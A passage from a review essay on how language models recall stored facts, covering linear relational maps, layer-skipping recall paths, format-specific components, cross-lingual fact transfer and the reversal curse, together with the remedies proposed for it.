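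The differences between relations persist in newer models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B. The linear map agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. To see why, they measured what the model associates with each subject in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", without using any information about the relation. The map tended to work better when the answer was more prominent among these associations (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations). They conclude that success depends mostly on what the subject's vector already contains, and less on the relation. They also cite a finding by Merullo and colleagues that the maps work better when subject and object often appear together in the pretraining text, so the shared format may depend on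 co-occurrence.

Some high scores are less impressive than they look, partly because both studies compared only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where people had studied, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can reproduce that token without containing any information about the person. A relation with few possible answers, such as the gender of a first name, is also easier to imitate. But a small set of answers cannot explain the result for capitals, because each country has a different one.

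### The attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup

A linear map shows how the model can extract a fact once it is in the subject's vector, but not how the fact got there. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain this at the level of single neurons. They chose a narrow task, naming the sport an athlete plays, and reduced it to a stack of five MLP layers from a pretrained model. The input was the sum of the vectors for the tokens in the athlete's name. The output was a vector in which each sport had its own direction, as the work on linear maps would suggest. These layers gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

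The researchers had a small network that demonstrably recalled facts, and they knew the format of its input and output, but they could not work out how it got from one to the other. They report that they mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal, although they ruled out some simple hypotheses.

One possible reason for the failure is that there was no method to discover. A network that adds numbers can follow a rule, and researchers can look for the intermediate steps of that rule. But nothing in the name "LeBron James" implies basketball, so a network has to memorise the connection. It can store thousands of such connections across the same neurons, in any arrangement that gives the right combined output, and no part of that arrangement needs to mean anything on its own. The failure is weak evidence for this explanation, since better tools might have found a method. But the explanation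 fits the results of Zucchet and colleagues, whose models had to learn random attributes separately for each person.

The results of Hernandez and of Nanda are compatible if the model memorises arbitrary facts one by one but writes them into the subject's vector in a common format. Rohweder and colleagues similarly suggest that a process like a lookup fills in the vector and the relation then selects from it. If so, recall combines the second and third answers about what models learn, because the model recalls separate facts from a format organised by relation.

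### Several routes to the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the second step more closely and asked which layers must process the name before the model can answer. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each with 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

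They first found the point at which the name needs no further processing. An operation they call lock takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer $\ell$ and copies them into all later layers:

$$h_{\ell+k}\leftarrow h_\ell\quad\text{for all } k>0$$

The rest of the prompt continues through the network as usual. If the model still answers "German", the answer did not depend on the layers above $\ell$ changing the vectors for the name. The earliest $\ell$ for which this held averaged 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, although for some facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

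A second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It requires a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Suppose the candidate path is layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel", and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The layers in between receive vectors from the Bill Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name. If it answers "English", at least one of them was necessary.

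Hochman and colleagues built each path step by step, always skipping as many layers as possible. In the Merkel example, jumping from the initial vectors to layer 5 produced the wrong answer, "English", but jumping to layer 4 worked, and from there the search could jump to layer 8. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end early, to see whether deeper layers could do the same work. The second search found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

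| Average over prompts | LLaMA, main path | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting the initial vectors | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Paths in which an earlier step must send information to later tokens | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |
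| Wrong answers when later layers receive only the path's final vectors | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

In Qwen, 78.6% of the main paths skipped at least one layer, but in LLaMA only 33.1% did. For about two thirds of the facts in LLaMA, every layer from the first to the end of the path was necessary. The evidence against recall in a single layer is much stronger than the evidence that recall skips layers, since nearly all paths had several steps.

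The last row of the table conflicts with the idea that the model first completes its description of the subject and then extracts the answer from it. When the later layers received only the finished vectors, with all earlier ones replaced by those from the Bill Gates run, LLaMA got 44.5% of the answers wrong. In those cases, attention heads had to collect information about Merkel from several stages of processing. Replacing the finished vectors and those above them made both models fail in over 99% of cases, so the models almost always needed these vectors, even when they weren't enough to produce the answer.

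Parts of different paths were also sometimes interchangeable. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a main path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact. For 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, at least one of these hybrids produced the right answer. Their search tried only a few of the possible combinations, so there are probably more paths than they found.

It is less clear whether the models normally use the alternative paths, which appeared only under intervention. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that these paths may be leftovers from training with no role in normal recall. Their depth also depended on the test. In LLaMA, the alternative paths ended at layer 13.93 on average when the skipped layers received vectors from the Bill Gates run, but at layer 17.73 when those layers received the latest vectors on the path. The main paths barely changed, so the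 claim that recall takes several steps is better supported than the claim about where the alternative paths lie.

### Whether a fact has a location

Researchers who first claimed that a fact has a location placed it in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. The token position has held up fairly well. Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues (2023) and Hochman and colleagues (2026) all found that recall depends heavily on the vectors at the subject's name, although half or more of the paths in the 2026 study also had to send information onward to be complete.

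The claim about layers has not held up in its original form. For most facts, no single layer's processing of the name is enough to produce the answer, and attention heads supply some of the facts. Zhang and colleagues compared direct statements with indirect references and found that the layers involved can also depend on the training text. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", and suggest that multi-step recall may explain why edits can work in layers that tracing does not identify.

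Their conclusion that the knowledge is spread over several layers goes further than the experiment supports. Isolate shows that the model needs a layer, but that layer may not store any part of the fact. It might combine the tokens of the name, or convert the vector into a form the next layer can use. Lock has a similar limitation. It shows that by about layer 5 in LLaMA, the vectors for "Angela Merkel" are good enough for the rest of the network to produce "German". They may already contain the language, or only identify the person well enough for attention heads in later layers to supply it.

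## Whether one stored fact serves every form of question

Nearly all the recall experiments used unfinished sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The same fact can also be tested with an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to check. A database that stores (France, capital, Paris) can answer all of these from one entry, and correcting that entry corrects every answer. Conceptually organised knowledge would work similarly, since the form of the question would affect only how the model finds the link between France and Paris and how it uses that link.

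A lookup table of triplets would also have one source per fact. A model that used a different source for each kind of question would therefore be less orderly than a table of separate facts, and much less orderly than a network of concepts.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva looked in two ways for a single source behind a model's answers to different forms of a question. They tracked facts during training to see whether each became available in every question format at once, and they searched trained models for the components that support each format.

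### Facts that arrive in one format before another

The training experiment used 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and the instruments that musicians play. Each fact appeared in six formats, with ten phrasings per format.

A fact $f$ emerges in format $t$ at the first checkpoint where the model reliably gives the right answer. Elhelo and colleagues set this at an average probability of 0.6, after rescaling so that guessing counts as zero. A format emerges when the model reliably answers at least 25% of the facts in it. If all formats use one source, then

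$$E(f,t)\le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\,E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where $E(f,t)$ is the step at which the fact emerges in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ is the earliest step at which it emerges in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the step at which format $t$ itself emerges. For example, suppose the model can complete the sentence about France's capital at step 80,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. If it can do so only at step 200,000, it violates the inequality.

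Elhelo and colleagues left out fact-format pairs that could not test the prediction, such as those where the fact emerged first in that format. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9% violated the inequality. The share was 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. With stricter and looser probability thresholds, the share ranged from 33.5% to 50.9% across the two models.

| Format | Example | Format emerges (training step) | Facts that arrive on time |
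|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?", with two options | 868,000 | 41.9% |
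| Verification | "The capital city of France is Paris." True or false? | Final stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

A fact that arrives on time may still have a separate source for each format, since the model could have learned all of those sources by then. Late arrivals are evidence against a single source, but weaker evidence than the 47.9% figure implies. A model that can answer a quarter of the multiple-choice questions may still be poor at multiple choice, and so may get a question wrong even when it has stored the fact. One stored fact could also be strong enough for an easy format but too weak for a hard one. For example, choosing Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing the name.

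Some of the results fit this second explanation, that the formats differ in difficulty. When a fact had emerged in one of the two multiple-choice formats, only 3% to 42% of the time did it also emerge on schedule in formats other than verification. When it had emerged in sentence completion, it emerged on schedule in other formats 62% to 94% of the time. But a difference in difficulty cannot explain why some facts emerged in completion and then emerged late in the supposedly easier multiple choice.

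Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether facts and formats contribute independently to the log-probability of the right answer. They split it into five parts:

$$\log P(\text{right answer}) = m + a_{\text{fact}} + b_{\text{format}} + c_{\text{fact, format}} + e_{\text{phrasing}}$$

$m$ is the overall average, $a$ is how well the model knows the fact, $b$ is how easy the format is, and $e$ is the variation between phrasings. The interaction term $c$ is high or low when the model does unusually well or badly on a particular fact in a particular format. Elhelo and colleagues argue that $c$ should be zero if there is a single source. They rejected the hypothesis that $c$ is zero at every checkpoint, and in the final model the interaction explained 23% of the variance.

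That figure has the same weakness as the count of late arrivals. If log-probability rises faster with a fact's strength in one format than in another, the interaction will not be zero even if a single stored fact serves every format. Differences between facts explained 35% of the variance, and differences between formats only 3%. Phrasing within a format explained the remaining 39%, so a change of wording mattered more than the match between fact and format.

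### Components for one fact in one format

The second experiment looked inside finished models: OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B, with a smaller test on Gemma-2-27B. Sentence completion does not suit models trained to follow instructions, so Elhelo and colleagues replaced it with two-hop questions where the data allowed. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask, which is a selection of MLP neurons and attention heads to switch off. The training minimised four terms together:

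$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{nec}}+\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}+\mathcal L_{\text{spec}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{spar}}$$

- Necessity: switching off the selected components should reduce the right answer to chance level.
- Sufficiency: when meaningless letters replace "France" in the prompt, restoring the selected components' activations from a normal run should bring the answer back.
- Specificity: neither operation should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
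- Sparsity: the selection should be as small as possible.

They then tested each mask on phrasings not used in the search. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask's components reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy that the meaningless letters had removed. In Gemma-2-27B, the reductions ranged from 10% to 93%, and accuracy on the other formats and facts changed by at most 2%.

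Elhelo and colleagues first prevented the masks for one fact from sharing components across formats. When they lifted this restriction, the masks still had little in common. Two masks shared about 5% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of them, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers.

The separation was cleaner when the model had to produce an answer than when it had to choose or judge one. Elhelo and colleagues calculated an entanglement score, which is 0 when removing the components destroys the target answer and affects nothing else. It averaged 0.11 for open, fill-in-the-blank and two-hop questions, and 0.21 for the two multiple-choice formats and verification. The score can be high because the removal damages other answers or because it fails to suppress the target, so it doesn't measure only how much the formats share.

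Models depended less on the components for the question's format when they used chain of thought. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing these components reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for other formats had the opposite pattern. The most harmful of these removals reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% after reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on several format-specific sources. This is plausible, because a model that writes "The Eiffel Tower is in France" before choosing an option has turned a multiple-choice question into a sentence to complete. However, a longer answer also gives any removal more chances to cause an error.

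### One store with several ways to read it

A model might store (France, capital, Paris) once and use different components to retrieve it for each format. Elhelo and colleagues argue that the specificity results rule out the simple version of this explanation. If a mask contained the shared store, switching it off would impair the model's answers about that fact in every format. If it contained general machinery for multiple choice, switching it off would impair answers about every fact in that format. Neither happened, so the components must be specific to both the fact and the format. Elhelo and colleagues add that a retrieval mechanism this specific already encodes which fact it retrieves, so calling it retrieval instead of storage would not change their conclusion.

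This argument applies to the components they found, but the model could also have a shared store they did not find. The search penalised any mask that harmed the fact in other formats, so it would have avoided a shared store. The sufficiency test doesn't rule one out either, because it restored activations from a run on the intact prompt. A shared store in an earlier layer could have supplied the answer in that run, and components that merely passed it on would also count as sufficient. A more direct test would look for components whose removal harms one fact in every format and leaves other facts intact.

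The sample was also narrow. In the main experiments, the masks covered 17 to 51 facts for each combination of relation and model, and the model could already state all of them in every format. The experiment therefore shows that well-known facts depend partly on format-specific components, but not how much of each fact those components hold.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a shared component, though for whole entities rather than single facts. They gave each model varied prompts about 200 well-known people and places, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each entity, they selected the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

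To test whether recall depended on such a neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a negative number. For Barack Obama's neuron, a factor of −3 reduced a recall score for facts about him from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was selective for 131 of the 200 entities. In the reverse test, they replaced the name with "X", gave X the average vector of all the entities and activated a single entity's neuron. They used only questions that the model could answer when the real name was present, such as "Who is the spouse of X?". The right answer was among the model's top five tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

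Yona and colleagues' search mostly selected the same neuron when they changed the spelling of "Barack Obama" or gave the name of Paris in other languages. Different questions about an entity can therefore share an early step that identifies it. This step affects recall of both Obama's spouse and his birthplace, so it is not itself a stored fact. The recall tests used only open questions, and the causal effects were weaker in the six other models. These results are compatible with those of Elhelo and colleagues if a model identifies the subject the same way for all questions and then uses more specialised components.

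### Wording can hide a fact that the model has stored

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) measured how wording affects whether a model uses a stored fact when the prompt contradicts it. They tested 31 models, repeating a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues. They began each prompt with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. The model could follow the prompt and answer "London", or use the stored fact and answer "Warsaw".

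Changing the form of the question could reverse which answer a model favoured. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital when the prompt continued in question-and-answer form, but it did so in 71% of cases after "The capital of Poland is" and in 95% after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Across five wordings, the rate varied by only 7 to 16 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, but by up to 90 points in Pythia, an older family of open models, and up to 82 points in the Ministral-3 models.

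Unrelated text also affected the models' answers. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the false statement's answer in 93% of cases, up from 29% without the passage. In many other models, similar text made the memorised answer more likely.

These results show that a model can fail to give a fact in one wording and give it readily in another, even though its weights are the same. A single failed question is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing. The results are not evidence that a model stores the same fact more than once, because they concern whether it answers from memory or from the prompt. The phrase "of course" may signal that the answer is common knowledge.

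### Facts learned in another language

Translating a question changes its words but not the fact it asks about. If a model links facts to concepts rather than words, it should be able to learn a fact in English and state it in Persian. This is hard to test because the model may also have learned the fact from Persian text.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by removing facts from the Persian training text. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They tested 500 facts, for example that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. For each fact, the model scored five versions of a sentence, one with the right answer and four with plausible wrong ones.

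| Persian training text | Correct in Persian, for facts the model got right in English | Correct in Persian, for facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences removed | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with both subject and object removed | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 35.6% | 19.7% |

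In the fairest test, Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject. Of the facts the model got right in English, it then got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. This gap of 15.5 points is evidence of transfer, because the model without Persian training had a gap of only 3.4 points. Still, most facts did not transfer. The share that did is probably below 39.9%, since a model picking at random among five answers would be right about a fifth of the time.

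Removing only the sentences that contained both a fact's subject and its object did not hide the fact from the model. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the connection from neighbouring sentences. Neutral sentences that mentioned the subject without stating any facts made the results worse. Familiarity with Einstein's Persian name evidently did not help the model use what it knew about him in English, although repetition in the neutral sentences may also have hurt the results.

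Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English text. It was close to the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 51% for those with 1 to 10 million, the most frequent group. With the full Persian text, the model answered 82% correctly in that group. Oji and colleagues tested only one small model and two languages with different scripts, but they cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues in which larger models recalled more facts without becoming much better at transferring them between languages.

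Other studies suggest that the language of the training text matters. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) notes that translating a question into English can produce a plausible but wrong answer when the model learned the fact in another language. Elhelo and colleagues cite a finding by Blum and colleagues (2025) that models can develop either unified or separate representations of the same facts across languages. Transfer between languages therefore seems to depend on the training.

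Some of these failures occur because the model can't retrieve a fact it has stored. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that using other languages as context helped models state facts that they had missed when asked directly. This also helped with facts that Wikipedia contains in every language tested, including the language of the question. A model's training text may therefore have included a fact in the language of the question, and the model may still need context in another language to state it.

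### Tacit knowledge and a common cause

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its internal causes match the rule, even though no one can simply read the rule from the system. Davies placed this between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. Knowledge is explicit if someone can read the rule or fact directly from the system, as in a program with a database of statements. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever the cause.

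Davies set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings. Budding takes this to be true of text.
- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning have some physical property in common, which leads the system to process them in the same way. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.
- Causal systematicity: a common internal cause produces the outputs that belong to the same pattern. All the inputs that ask where the Eiffel Tower is, for example, reach "Paris" through one mechanism.

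Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed representations could have syntactic structure. The activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs involving coffee share. Budding proposes a weaker condition, that inputs with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Her evidence for causal systematicity is the ROME experiment by Meng and colleagues. When they changed one fact in the weights, the answers to paraphrases usually changed too, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. She calls this evidence preliminary because the effects were imperfect and the common cause might extend over several layers.

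The 2026 results are a problem for this argument if the pattern includes every question format. Elhelo and colleagues could suppress the answer to an open question about France's capital with little effect on the multiple-choice answer, so the two answers do not share all their causes. Tests with paraphrases could easily have missed this, because a paraphrase can change the wording of a question without changing what the model has to do with the fact.

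Budding's best reply is that Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern. Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five phrasings and found that it also worked on two new ones. So different wordings within a format do have a common cause, and the evidence for this is more direct than the evidence from ROME. The search also penalised components that several formats share, so it cannot rule them out. Redundant recall paths don't count against her view either, as long as each path serves every format.

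The problem with this reply is that it replaces knowledge of one fact with separate pieces of knowledge, each about how to answer one kind of question. If the patterns become narrow enough, every input has its own mechanism, which is the memorisation Davies wanted to exclude. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found have the opposite problem, because each affects many facts about an entity. This difficulty does not arise in Budding's main example, because her imaginary network contains only one fact about each landmark, the city it is in. To attribute tacit knowledge of France's capital to a model, she needs a cause specific to that fact and common to all the ways of asking about it. These experiments neither found such a cause nor ruled one out.

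## Whether a fact learned in one direction can be used in the other

Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can later say both who Tereshkova was and who the first woman in space was. If a model stored this fact under Tereshkova's name, it might not be able to retrieve it when a question leaves out the name.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave that name to the failure of models trained on "A is B" when tested on "B is A". But the reversed statement isn't always true, since dogs are mammals but not all mammals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore restricts the test to valid inverses, such as "child of" for "parent of".

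### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each of these groups had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A third group gave facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such statements hold in either order. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3 models on all three groups and asked them about the facts in the first two.

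When the question followed the training order, the largest model (175 billion parameters) gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. When the question reversed the order, the model was right at most 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the right name was no more probable after the description than a random name from the training set, so there was no sign of even a weak link. Other training settings, a Llama-1 model and a dataset more than ten times as large gave the same result.

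In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they named the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son.

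This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities. It used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, which exaggerates the gap, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry, probably because text about a celebrity's family usually starts with the celebrity.

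The reversal curse also affected instructions. Berglund and colleagues finetuned Llama-1 models on sentences that specified how to answer certain questions. The models followed over 80% of these instructions when the sentence gave the question before the answer, and under 7% when it gave the answer first.

### Later models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether each model could complete each fact in its original context. Of the facts it could complete, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Turning on GPT-5's reasoning mode shrank the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions.

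The gap is far smaller than GPT-4's, but this doesn't show that newer models have learned to infer the reverse of a fact. A fact from Wikipedia probably appears elsewhere on the web, often in the other order. Some reversed questions also contained extra clues to make the answer unique. The failure persists with invented facts, which don't have these problems. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity data from 2023, and it scored near zero.

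Calderon and colleagues found that models did no worse on reversed questions than on forward ones when the questions were multiple-choice, and nine models did better. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the forward fact. For example, if the question is which band the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form, and "Love and Money" is an option, the model can recall that band's members and check whether Paterson is one of them.

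### What next-token training leaves out

The cause lies in which predictions the training text requires. For a statement that gives A and then B, the training error is

$$-\log p(A,B)=-\log p(A)-\log p(B\mid A)$$

For the sentence about Daphne Barrington, this works as follows:

1. The model predicts her name from whatever precedes it, which doesn't mention the film.
2. With the name in view, it predicts the film. Errors at this point strengthen the path from the name to the film.
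3. The document ends. At no point did the model have to predict the name with the film in view.

On the usual account of recall, training on this sentence changes the MLP layers so that they add information about the film to the vector for Daphne Barrington's name, but not so that they add her name to the vector for the film's title.

The forward prediction does contain the information that the reverse question needs. By Bayes' rule,

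$$p(A\mid B)=\frac{p(A)\,p(B\mid A)}{\sum_{A'}p(A')\,p(B\mid A')}$$

To use this formula, the model would have to go through every person $A'$ it has learned about and work out how likely each is to have directed the film. Next-token training does nothing to encourage such a search. A multiple-choice question reduces the search to a few names.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that the failure occurs in a simplified transformer with one layer. Suppose it learns that Ada directed *Dawn* and Ben directed *Dusk*. It takes one entity and one relation as input and gives them equal attention. It stores everything it learns in a single weight matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each possible answer. To score the answers, it adds the entity's column to the relation's column. The vector for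 the inverse relation, "directed by", is the negative of the vector for "directed", so for a reversed question the model subtracts the "directed" column instead of adding it.

Many matrices would give the right films. Under the assumptions of the proof, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm that still puts each right answer ahead by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. For two people and two films, the solution in the proof works out as follows, with every weight multiplied by 12:

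$$
\begin{array}{l|rr|rr|r}
 & \text{Ada} & \text{Ben} & \textit{Dawn} & \textit{Dusk} & \text{directed}\\
\hline
\text{Ada} & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & -2\\
\text{Ben} & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & -2\\
\hline
\textit{Dawn} & 7 & -5 & 0 & 0 & 2\\
\textit{Dusk} & -5 & 7 & 0 & 0 & 2
\end{array}
$$

To complete "Ada directed", the model adds the first and last columns. *Dawn* gets 9, and every other answer gets −3. To answer who directed *Dawn*, it subtracts the last column from the *Dawn* column. Ada and Ben both get 2, and both films get −2. The model has learned that the answer is a person, but not which person. That information would have to be in the upper right block, which maps films to people, but this block stays at zero because no training example had a film as its input. Ma and colleagues prove that the right person ties with all the other people whenever there is more than one pair.

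Ma and colleagues built the concept of an inverse relation into the simplified model's vectors. The model still fails to use the fact in reverse, so in this case the missing part is the path from the film to the person. The proof doesn't carry over directly to real models, because they have many layers and their vectors for different entities overlap.

### The identity bridge

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is to add statements with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. In the matrix, such statements require positive weights from each person to the same person and from each film to the same film. Three of the four blocks then contain the pattern that matches each entity with itself or its partner. If a single number stands for the strength of this pattern in each block, the effect on the nuclear norm is easy to see:

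$$
\left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_*=\sqrt5\approx 2.24,\qquad
\left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_*=2
$$

Gradient descent fills the empty corner because doing so lowers the norm, even though no training example requires it. Ma and colleagues prove that the right person then scores above every other answer.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 100 randomly matched couples. With statements like "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversal and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The method worked only after they reworded the statement as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. The model then answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with none after training on the forward facts alone. A test with parents and children gave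 similar results.

The success was sensitive to the length of the names and to weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. It was 55% at the best weight decay value but 12% at half that value.

The reworded statement may also train the model to go from Bob to Alice, even though the text never puts Bob's name first. This would happen if the model internally resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob. It would explain why the plain version failed, although the proof treats the two versions as equivalent.

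### Reversed text and masked words

A more direct remedy is to train the model on reversed text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once normally and once in reverse. They kept names intact, so a reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". The model then has to predict the son's name from text that includes his mother's.

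Golovneva and colleagues tested whether models could reverse random pairs of code names. With standard training, accuracy on held-out reversals was 0%, even though the model saw half of the pairs in both orders. Training on reversed text with names kept intact raised accuracy to 100%. Reversing the words within names as well gave 95.8% for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the model could not convert a long backwards name into its normal form.

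On Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, reverse training raised the model's accuracy at identifying a person from all six attributes from 0% to 99.0%. The model still scored 0% when given only the birth date. In a reversed biography, the name comes near the end, after all the attributes, so the model learns to predict it from their combination. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same dependence on preceding text in the forward direction when each person had only one biography.

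The gains were much smaller on real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name a celebrity when given the name of the celebrity's parent. With ten attempts per question, accuracy was 10.4% after reverse training and 3.9% after standard training with the same amount of computation.

Masked language modelling, the method used to train BERT, also makes a model predict the earlier part of a statement from the later part. Masked finetuning adapts this method to models that read from left to right. Each training example contains a statement twice, first with some words hidden and then in full, and only predictions in the second copy count towards the training error. If the first copy hides Daphne Barrington's name, the model has to predict the name in the second copy after reading the film title in the first.

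### One fact or two entries

These remedies could work because the model learns to treat both directions as a single fact, or because it stores a second entry for the reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which, using four benchmarks:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations. The researchers trained small models on it from scratch and held out the reverse of 200 facts.
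- Nonsense Entities has comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity is the dataset of invented celebrities from 2023.
- Semantic Structure copies a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the names and properties.

In all four, training included other facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. Ordinary next-token training still gave accuracy near 0% on the held-out reversals, and both kinds of masking did better. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the masked training without ever hiding the source, the entity that comes first in the training statement.

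| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Masked finetuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last condition did not cover Semantic Structure. On the two benchmarks that use words, the first column comes from BERT-large and the second from Gemma-3 4B, a 2025 Google model. The difference between these columns may therefore be due to the models rather than the training method.

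The drop to 0% means that seeing the statement from both sides was not enough. The models had to practise predicting the source from the target. In masked finetuning, a model wrote the source's name in the second copy even when the name wasn't hidden in the first, but then it could copy the name from the first copy. Producing the name therefore helped only when the model had to work out which name it was.

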